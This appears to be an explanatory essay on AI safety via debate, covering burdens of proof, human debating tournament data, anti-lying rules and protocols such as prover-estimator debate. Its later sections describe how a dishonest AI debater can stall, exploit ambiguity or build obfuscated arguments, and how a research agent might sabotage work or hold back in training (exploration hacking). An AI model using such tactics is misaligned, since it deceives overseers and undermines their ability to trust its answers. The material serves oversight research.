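A burden of proof is a rule that one answer loses unless its case passes a set threshold. Suppose the judge's impression of a debate is a number, x, which is higher when the case for "yes" looks stronger. Across debates, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +1 when "yes" is true and −1 when "no" is true. The judge answers "yes" when x is above the threshold.

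| Threshold | Wrong when "yes" is true | Wrong when "no" is true | Total error if "yes" is true half the time | Total error if "yes" is true 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 19% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 7% |
| 1.10 | 54% | 2% | 28% | 7% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.1% | 42% | 9% |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 makes the judge much less likely to accept a false "yes" but much more likely to reject a true one. This raises the total error if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, but more than halves it if "yes" is correct only 10% of the time.

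We can find the best threshold by adding log-odds. With these distributions, an impression of x shifts the log-odds of "yes" by 2x. Before the debate, the log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, so the total is zero when x is 1.10. The judge should say "yes" above that point and "no" below it. For debates in which each argument is independent evidence, Kovařík and Carey likewise start with the judge's initial log-odds, add the strength of the arguments for "yes", and subtract the strength of those for "no".

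The improvement comes from knowing that "yes" is rare. An overseer who ignored the debate and always answered "no" would be wrong 10% of the time, which is better than the judge does with a threshold of 0. Moving the threshold doesn't make the judge better at telling true from false, because the averages for the two kinds of question are still two standard deviations apart. If better arguments moved the averages three standard deviations apart, the judge would be wrong 7% of the time on both kinds of question with the threshold still at 0.

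The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly accepting "this drug is safe" does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the best threshold is again 1.10, even when half of such drugs are safe.

An overseer can easily apply the correction twice. A judge who knows that "yes" is rare may already demand stronger evidence for it. If the overseer adds the same burden, the threshold is effectively 2.20 and the total error rises from 7% to about 9%. The base rate can also be out of date. If "yes" is correct for half of new questions, a threshold of 1.10 gives a total error of 28%, compared with 16% without a burden.

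A burden of proof can also offset an answer effect. Suppose "yes" is easier to defend whether or not it is true, so that the average is +1.5 when "yes" is true and −0.5 when "no" is true. With a threshold of 0, the judge is wrong 7% of the time when "yes" is true and 31% of the time when "no" is true. Moving the threshold to 0.5 brings both error rates back to 16%. Finding that 0.5 requires questions whose answers are known, some "yes" and some "no", whereas finding a komi for speaking order does not.

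### What a burden does to the debaters

In the original debate game, the debaters choose their own answers. A threshold of 1.10 gives the fewest wrong verdicts on a fixed set of debates, but under it a debater who correctly answers "yes" beats an opponent who answers "no" only 46% of the time. Both debaters would therefore do better to answer "no", and would learn to do so even when they know that "yes" is true.

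With a threshold below 1, the truthful answer still wins more than half the time on both kinds of question. An overseer who wanted a heavier burden of proof could leave it out of training and apply it only to the final verdict. The debaters would then have no reason to avoid "yes", and the overseer would benefit from knowing that "yes" is usually false.

### Reading a reply in light of what it answers

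A threshold reduces the judge's impression to a single total. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that a judge with little time can do better by considering which argument each reply answers.

In their model, a listener has to choose between two outcomes, each favoured by one debater. Five aspects of the question each support one side or the other, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three aspects support. Only the debaters know which side each aspect supports. A debater can only point to an aspect that actually supports their own side. The listener has time for two arguments, from one debater or from both.

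The five aspects can combine in 32 ways. For each format, Glazer and Rubinstein count the combinations that lead to the wrong outcome, with a toss-up counting as half a mistake.

| Format | Rule | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Only debater 1 speaks | Any two arguments win | 10 |
| Only debater 1 speaks | Two arguments about consecutive aspects win | 5 |
| Only debater 1 speaks | Two arguments from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5, win | 4 |
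| Both speak at once | The best possible rule | 5 |
| Debater 2 replies to debater 1 | The best possible rule | 3 |

If any two arguments are enough to win, debater 1 wins wrongly in all ten combinations where exactly two aspects are in their favour. Dividing the aspects into two groups and requiring both arguments to come from the same group removes most of these mistakes. A debater with three favourable aspects must have at least two in the same group, so one who deserves to win always can. A debater with only two wins wrongly only if both are in the same group, which happens in four of the ten combinations.

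The best result comes from letting debater 2 reply, with a rule such as this one:

| Debater 1 argues from aspect | Debater 2 wins only by replying with aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All five aspects count equally towards the correct outcome, and none provides information about another. Yet neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a good enough reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule with only three mistakes has at least one pair like this, so no fixed ranking of the arguments by strength could produce such a rule.

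This is because the listener can also infer from a reply what the debater couldn't say. Suppose debater 1 argues from aspect 1. Debater 2 would win by replying with aspect 2, so a reply with aspect 3 shows that aspect 2 supports debater 1. The listener now knows that two aspects support debater 1 and one supports debater 2, although counting the arguments would give a tie. Debater 1 is right unless both remaining aspects support debater 2, so debater 1 has a 75% chance of being right.

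People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with one city where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The students may have assumed that nearby cities have similar schools, so Glazer and Rubinstein asked a third group to imagine that an expert had compared two television channels on each weekday and that an opponent had cited Tuesday's report. About 69% of these 58 students thought that Wednesday's report would be a better reply than Thursday's. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a debater who skips Wednesday seems to admit that Wednesday's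 report favours the opponent.

The rule with three mistakes would be hard to use outside the model, because a judge would have to memorise an arbitrary table. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a rule that people could state in words: a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes. Letting only one debater speak and requiring two cities from the same group leads to four, so a reply helps only if the judge interprets it well.

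The inference also depends on the debaters knowing everything and never overlooking a good reply. In the human debates on the reading task, honest debaters sometimes failed to use important evidence. A judge who treated every missing reply as an admission would count such oversights against them. The inference is safer when the omission is obvious. If Bob had answered the passport objection in the vacation debate by talking about Bali's beaches, a judge could reasonably have suspected that he had no answer.

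Glazer and Rubinstein mention a format that produces no mistakes. Debater 1 lists three aspects, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of them supports the other side. As in the repair for the machine, one debater makes a broad claim and the other has to find the flaw. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because they wanted to study how arguments and replies relate, and a list isn't an argument in their model. But it is the more useful result for an overseer, because the judge needs to check only one aspect.

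### Who should bear the burden

When neither side proves anything, the judge still has to decide who loses. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies this problem for an arbitrator who decides how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. Each side may have evidence, which it can hide but not fake. In the equilibrium Shin analyses, each side reports only the evidence that favours it, and the arbitrator's rule depends on how well informed each side is likely to be.

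As a simplified example, suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The plaintiff has proof 80% of the time when the claim is true, and the defendant has proof 30% of the time when it is false. Whoever has proof shows it and wins.

| If neither side shows proof | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff loses | 10% |
| A coin toss decides | 22.5% |
| The defendant loses | 35% |

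The plaintiff should bear the burden of proof because a plaintiff with a true claim could usually have proved it. If both sides stay silent, the claim has only a 22% chance of being true. The defendant's silence is weaker evidence, since defendants often have no proof even when they are right.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares hearing both sides with an arbitrator's own investigation. Hearing both sides is better, even when the arbitrator is as well informed as the two sides are on average, because the arbitrator can then place the burden of proof effectively. In one example, the two sides have proof 55% of the time on average. An arbitrator who found proof that often and guessed otherwise would be wrong 22.5% of the time, as would one who heard both sides but tossed a coin when neither presented proof. The error rate falls to 10% only because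 the arbitrator knows which side's silence should count against it.

In self-play, neither debater knows more than the other, but one answer may still be much easier to prove. An opponent who knows of a broken part can prove it in one statement, so an opponent's silence is strong evidence that the machine works. If the opponent overlooks each broken part 10% of the time, silence raises the chance that all 15 parts work from one in 32,768 to 24%.

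Even so, the claim is more likely to be false than true. The judge needs to consider both how rarely such claims are true, which counts against this one, and how easily the opponent could have refuted it, which makes the opponent's silence count in its favor, to decide where the burden should fall. If the opponent overlooked only 2% of broken parts, silence would raise the chance that the claim is true to 74%, and the claimant should win.

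### Side balance in human debating

International debating competitions assign sides at random (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022, *Self-Persuasion*), so over many debates neither side should have better teams. The debaters in that study became more convinced of whichever position they had to defend. Human debaters may therefore gain some of the advantage of believing what they say, even when their side is assigned.

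At the World Schools championships, the proposition defends the motion and the opposition attacks it. The results pages of Parlance 2025 list wins for each side, and the totals for the eight preliminary rounds differ a lot between two years:

| Year | Debates | Proposition's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 272 | 40.8% | 35.0–46.7% |
| 2025 | 230 | 52.2% | 45.7–58.6% |

The most lopsided of the eight motions in 2024 was about strict state secularism, which the proposition lost 26 times out of 34. Chance could account for that without the motion being unfair, since the eight results varied about as much as they would if the proposition had a 41% chance of winning each debate, whatever the motion. The difference between the years is harder to explain by chance. In the 2025 preliminary rounds listed in Parlance 2025, no motion was as one-sided, and the proposition won most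 debates on six of the eight.

A handicap based on one year's results would not have balanced the next year's debates. The proposition's log-odds of winning were −0.37 in 2024, so adding 0.37 to its score would have made that year even. With the same bonus in 2025, the proposition would have won 61% of debates.

These win rates also include any effect of speaking order, because the proposition always opens. World Schools debates partly compensate by letting the proposition close as well, with a short reply speech after the opposition's. In American policy debate, the side with the burden of proof likewise speaks first and last.

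Canadian university debating adjusts the length of speeches too. The government side, which proposes the motion, gives two seven-minute speeches and then a three-minute rebuttal. The opposition gives a seven-minute speech and then a ten-minute one. Each side has 17 minutes, but the government has only three minutes to answer the opposition's ten-minute speech. Since 2003, the government has been able to move one minute from its opening speech to its rebuttal.

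At a tournament in Montreal in 2006, the government side won 43.6% of 188 debates. The government teams happened to be slightly weaker, and neither side had a clear advantage once a statistical model allowed for that and other differences. Government teams that chose a longer rebuttal were between 13 and 21 percentage points less likely to win, depending on the model. The extra minute may not have caused the losses, because the teams chose it themselves. Teams with a weak case, for example, may have expected to need it. To find out, an organiser would have to assign speech lengths at random.

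A format with four teams makes it easier to separate the effect of side from the effect of speaking order, because each side has one team in the first half and another in the second. Teams score from zero to three points, so the average is 1.5. Parlance 2025 reports that in one round of 40 debates at a 2020 tournament, the government teams that opened the debate averaged 1.30 and the opposition teams that followed them averaged 1.75. Both sides averaged 1.48 in the second half. The government's disadvantage appeared only in the half where it spoke before hearing anyone else, although with only 40 debates, a gap this large could be due to chance.

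Some tournaments let teams correct the imbalance themselves. They offer three motions, and each team can veto one after learning which side it will defend. At a 2016 tournament listed by Parlance 2025, 27 affirmative teams vetoed a motion to ban litigation funding, compared with seven negative teams. On a motion about compensating victims of repeat offenders, 16 negative teams used their veto, compared with two affirmative teams. The debates held on that motion split nine to eight. As with bids for komi, the vetoes show what the players think is unfair, so the organiser doesn't need to measure the imbalance first. The even split doesn't prove that the motion was fair, because the teams that most expected to lose had avoided it.

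An overseer can't let AI debaters veto a question that needs an answer. The overseer also can't treat a lopsided result as a fault in the question, as a debating organiser would, because "no" may win most of the debates by being true. Setting the burden of proof so that both sides win equally often would remove the advantage of truth along with any other advantage.

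## Rules that cost a liar more than a truthful debater

An overseer who can't tell which debater is honest can still make both follow a rule that only a liar finds hard. Police do this when they question two friends separately, and they don't need to know beforehand whether the friends' story is true.

Debate designers have tried several rules that handicap a liar more than a truthful debater. The early ones work only if the truthful debater can find the flaw in a lie, and newer protocols are meant to remove this requirement.

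### Verified quotations

In the reading-task debates of Khan and colleagues, debaters put quotations from the hidden story between tags, and a program compared each one with the text, marking exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only the verified quotations. The same check applies to both sides and doesn't depend on which answer is right, but a truthful debater usually has a real passage to quote.

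A liar can get round the rule by quoting real passages that mislead. If a character shouts that she will never go home and then goes home two pages later, a liar can quote the first passage and leave out the second. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the general problem that every claim in an argument can be true while the conclusion doesn't follow. Their remedy lets the honest debater make the inference the subject of the next round, by asking which answer is better given the claims already made. No program can check the inference, so the judge has to understand the argument. The rule also can't be applied to the many questions that have no text to quote from.

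### Precommitment

Precommitment, which greatly helped the honest side in the MNIST games, requires each debater to keep the claim it states at the start. This barely restricts a truthful debater, whose answer would have stayed the same anyway, but it stops a liar from switching to whichever false answer best fits the evidence at the end.

A claim in words, unlike a digit, may have several meanings. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems before judges who knew less physics. When the rules forced dishonest debaters to commit to a claim, they often picked one they could reinterpret later.

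One problem concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but this doesn't cause a spill. Water would spill if the total displacement of ice and air increased, which it doesn't. The debater could therefore mean the ice alone when defending the increase, and the ice and air together when defending the spill.

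The judge couldn't simply rule against ambiguity. Each argument had a limit of 250 characters, so honest debaters were ambiguous too.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by letting a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy is the opponent as it was just after making the statement being questioned, so its answers can't depend on what came later. With a language model, this only requires deleting the later messages and then asking the question.

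In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy can't tell which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning.

| The copy's answer | What the honest debater does |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Attacks the claim that water spills |
| The ice and the air | Attacks the claim that displacement increases |
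| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Shows the judge both answers |
| Refuses to say | Shows the judge the refusal when the opponent relies on the claim |

The rules let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer it chooses. If a liar's copies are equally likely to give either meaning, asking ten times will produce both answers more than 99% of the time.

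This rule also puts truthful debaters at some disadvantage. If an honest copy misspeaks 5% of the time, it will make at least one mistake over ten questions in about 40% of cases. A judge would need to see how often each answer came up, not just the answer the questioner picked.

In theory, the rule makes debate far more powerful: if the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising but expected that a sufficiently evasive liar might still defeat it. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater benefits from agreeing with its own copies but also from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. That could make training unstable.

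### Stalling

None of these rules helps if the debate never reaches the liar's weak point. In the early experiments, where people argued in free text, dishonest debaters often steered the debate away from it. One honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

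Barnes and colleagues then set the subject of each round. Both debaters give a short argument of a few claims, and each objects to the other's claims. The next round deals with a single disputed objection. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round, so a debater gains nothing by changing the subject.

This left another way to stall. If chance decides which debater picks the next topic, a liar can pick the same question every time and keep the debate from reaching a claim that the judge can assess. Barnes and Christiano's answer was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for each pick, and to end the debate when neither side is willing to accept the deduction. A truthful debater who knows where the flaw is can reach it in a few rounds and lose few points, while a staller keeps losing them. But a liar can often keep a truthful debater from knowing where the flaw is, and then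 the truthful debater keeps losing points too.

### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument has a flaw somewhere that neither debater can efficiently locate. Suppose the question is whether a number with several hundred digits is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Bob truthfully says that it isn't prime. Alice says that it is, and argues as follows:

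1. If the number weren't prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root.
2. There is no factor in the lower part of that range.
3. There is no factor in the upper part.

Alice divides the range so that the factor is equally likely to be in either part. Bob is certain that one of her last two claims is false, but to tell which, he would have to learn something about the factor, and no known method finds factors of such numbers efficiently. So he guesses, and Alice divides the part he chose in the same way. After ten rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,024, and getting down to a single number would take hundreds more rounds. When the judge checks Alice's last claim, it is almost certainly true, so she wins.

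In the prime-counting game from the 2018 paper, Bob could point to the false half every time because he could count the primes himself. Here both debaters know that Alice is wrong, but knowing this doesn't help Bob.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and nothing obvious distinguished these arguments from honest ones. Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure one answer was wrong, because it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't find the mistake in an argument for it based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure.

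They also give a general recipe for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related statement that has an even chance of being true, then claims both that it is true and that it implies the answer. In the formal-logic version, exactly one of these two claims is false, and nobody knows which. Defending each claim in the same way gives four claims, then eight, and about a million after 20 levels, with still only one false claim at each level.

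### Why extra turns or points don't help

Giving Bob more turns barely improves his chance of finding a false claim. If one claim in a million is false and he can check a thousand of them, he finds it 0.1% of the time. Longer speeches don't help him locate it either. More computing power helps him search, but Alice can cancel a thousandfold increase by adding ten levels, each of which requires only two more short claims in the debate.

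Giving extra points to a debater who says, "There is a mistake in here somewhere, but I can't find it," fails for a different reason. A liar facing a long, true argument can say the same thing. The judge sees nearly the same debate in both cases, because every step that anyone checks in the true argument is correct and so is almost every step in the false one.

| If nobody finds a flaw, the judge | Long true argument | Long argument with one hidden flaw |
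|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | Right | Wrong |
| Rejects the argument | Wrong | Right |

A burden of proof can move the errors from one column to the other but can't remove both.

Checking steps at random works on some arguments. Suppose an argument can be wrong only if at least 10% of its steps contain mistakes. If it is wrong, 29 random checks would find a mistake 95% of the time, however long the argument is. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to search. Later protocols address each of these cases.

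### A truthful debater with less computing power

The 2018 proof gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one could always find the flaw in the liar's argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) instead handicaps the honest debater, which must win using not much more computation than it would need to solve the problem alone, even if the liar has no limit. If the honest debater can win with this handicap, it can also win when both debaters have equal computing power.

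The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, one step at a time.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice lies, an honest Bob can find a false step in her argument because each step is easy to check. An honest Alice's argument has no false steps, so any step Bob names will pass the check. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar in either role. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. The judge doesn't have to read the argument, because they can recover the relevant part by cross-examining copies of Alice.

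This assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, but the paper's main protocol lets their answers vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because its method is flawed. She has to state what share of people would agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob stops the debate there, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. If Bob lets the point pass, a random draw settles it, with a 75% chance of "flawed", and the debate continues. Each debater supplies part of the random number, so neither can rig the draw.

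The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time. That is enough, because the overseer can repeat the debate and go with the majority result, which would be right about 98% of the time over 101 independent repetitions. The researchers verified a version of this theorem with the proof checker Lean.

The theorem requires that if the share of people who say yes to any one question changes by a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times as much. The average of a large survey easily meets this condition, but whether the number of yes answers is odd or even doesn't, because one changed answer reverses it. The number of human judgements required grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With the constants in the paper, even a K of 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question.

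Both debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately, and the protocol treats those judgements as correct. The most restrictive condition is that the debater must write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. This prevents Alice's trick with the prime number, since she can't write a line for every possible factor. It also excludes truthful debaters whose reasons are too long to write out. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the human-readable version of a computation can be far too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own version is short.

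### One side claims, the other estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that are too long to write out. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
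2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims and for their combinations. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate returns to the second step.
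5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities, and the scoring is otherwise the same.

Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. Alice also gets a small reward at the start. On average, this reward is larger the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten subclaims, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so she averages zero, as she would by saying "too high". Bob can therefore admit, without losing, that he doesn't know where the mistake is, and Alice bears the burden of proof.

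In both halves of the main theorem, d is the number of times Alice divides a claim and ρ measures how easily small errors overturn her arguments.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a reply that holds her average to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can shrink by using more computation.

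So if Alice answers only 80% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can limit her reward to little more than 80% of what she would get by always telling the truth. If training reaches a point where Alice can't do better against a Bob who has adapted to her, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can also use doubt against a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 99 steps, all of them true. Bob says that one is false but he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Taken together, his estimates rule out the conclusion, but whichever step Alice picks, she can only show that he was off by one percentage point.

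Alice does better when the conclusion needs support from only a majority of 99 published papers, and 66 support it. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so Bob has to lower his estimate for each of the 66 by 26% on average. That gives Alice a much larger error to expose.

| Alice's argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Doubt Bob must cast on each subclaim | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
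| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| 99 steps, all of which must hold | 1 of 99 | 1% | 99 |

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρe of changing. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and repaired the error.

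If every argument for a true claim is unstable, a truthful Alice loses. A lying Alice still loses, so instability makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and debate the rest.

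I would put more weight on two other limits. First, each subclaim multiplies the proof's bound on Bob's work by eight. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so the 99 papers in the table could never form a single step. Second, the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which a trainer doesn't have, so ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

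### Ruling out sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who repaired the stability error, describes a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from her answers, and if it exceeds an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

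Bob can pick subclaims at random, without knowing which are false or estimating how likely each is to be false. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a false conclusion, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a random pick finds a wrong one at least about 26% of the time. Over d rounds, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, he catches her in at least one debate in 64 on average, so about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything over three rounds would take nearly a million judgements if every claim had 99 subclaims.

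This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average like the earlier one. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice, which should make training easier.

The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them. Verifying such an argument then takes on the order of ρ^d questions, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. For a chain of steps that must all hold, this is as many questions as it would take to check every step. A cleverer rule of the same kind therefore can't solve this problem for a truthful debater who has only a fragile argument.

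Both guarantees assume that the final human judgement is correct, but repeating the debate makes at least one error more likely. A truthful Alice should win all 190 debates, but if the judge errs 1% of the time, she has an 85% chance of losing at least one. The overseer could allow a few losses, but would then need about 800 debates to tell her apart from a liar, who would lose about 2.5% of them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses the same trade-off when one person questions a single AI system. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail, so a review can have too many checks as well as too few.

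For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper recommends giving the two debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and training Bob several times for each change to Alice. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters different jobs, but its critic argued against every solution instead of estimating how likely each one was to be right. The experiment therefore didn't test the part of the protocol meant to stop obfuscation.

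### What must hold besides the rules

A theorem about the rules says which strategy is best, but not whether a trained system will adopt it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work through what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the system with prover-estimator debate and then has to defend four claims:

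1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play those strategies give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low once the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The protocol's theorem supports only the second claim, and only if the arguments are stable and human judgements are mostly right on the questions people see.

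The first claim may be the hardest to establish. A system could avoid trying a strong counterargument during training because success would reinforce it, so the debates would look finished when they weren't. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

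For the third claim, the developer would keep training the system on debates while it is in use, so that new kinds of questions don't gradually make it less honest.

The fourth claim depends on where the system works. In the sketch, the research agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. If 1% of its results were false, a thousand projects would produce ten bad papers, which a company could survive. The same error rate would be unacceptable for a system that could do irreversible damage with a single action. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument like this, even for the research agent.
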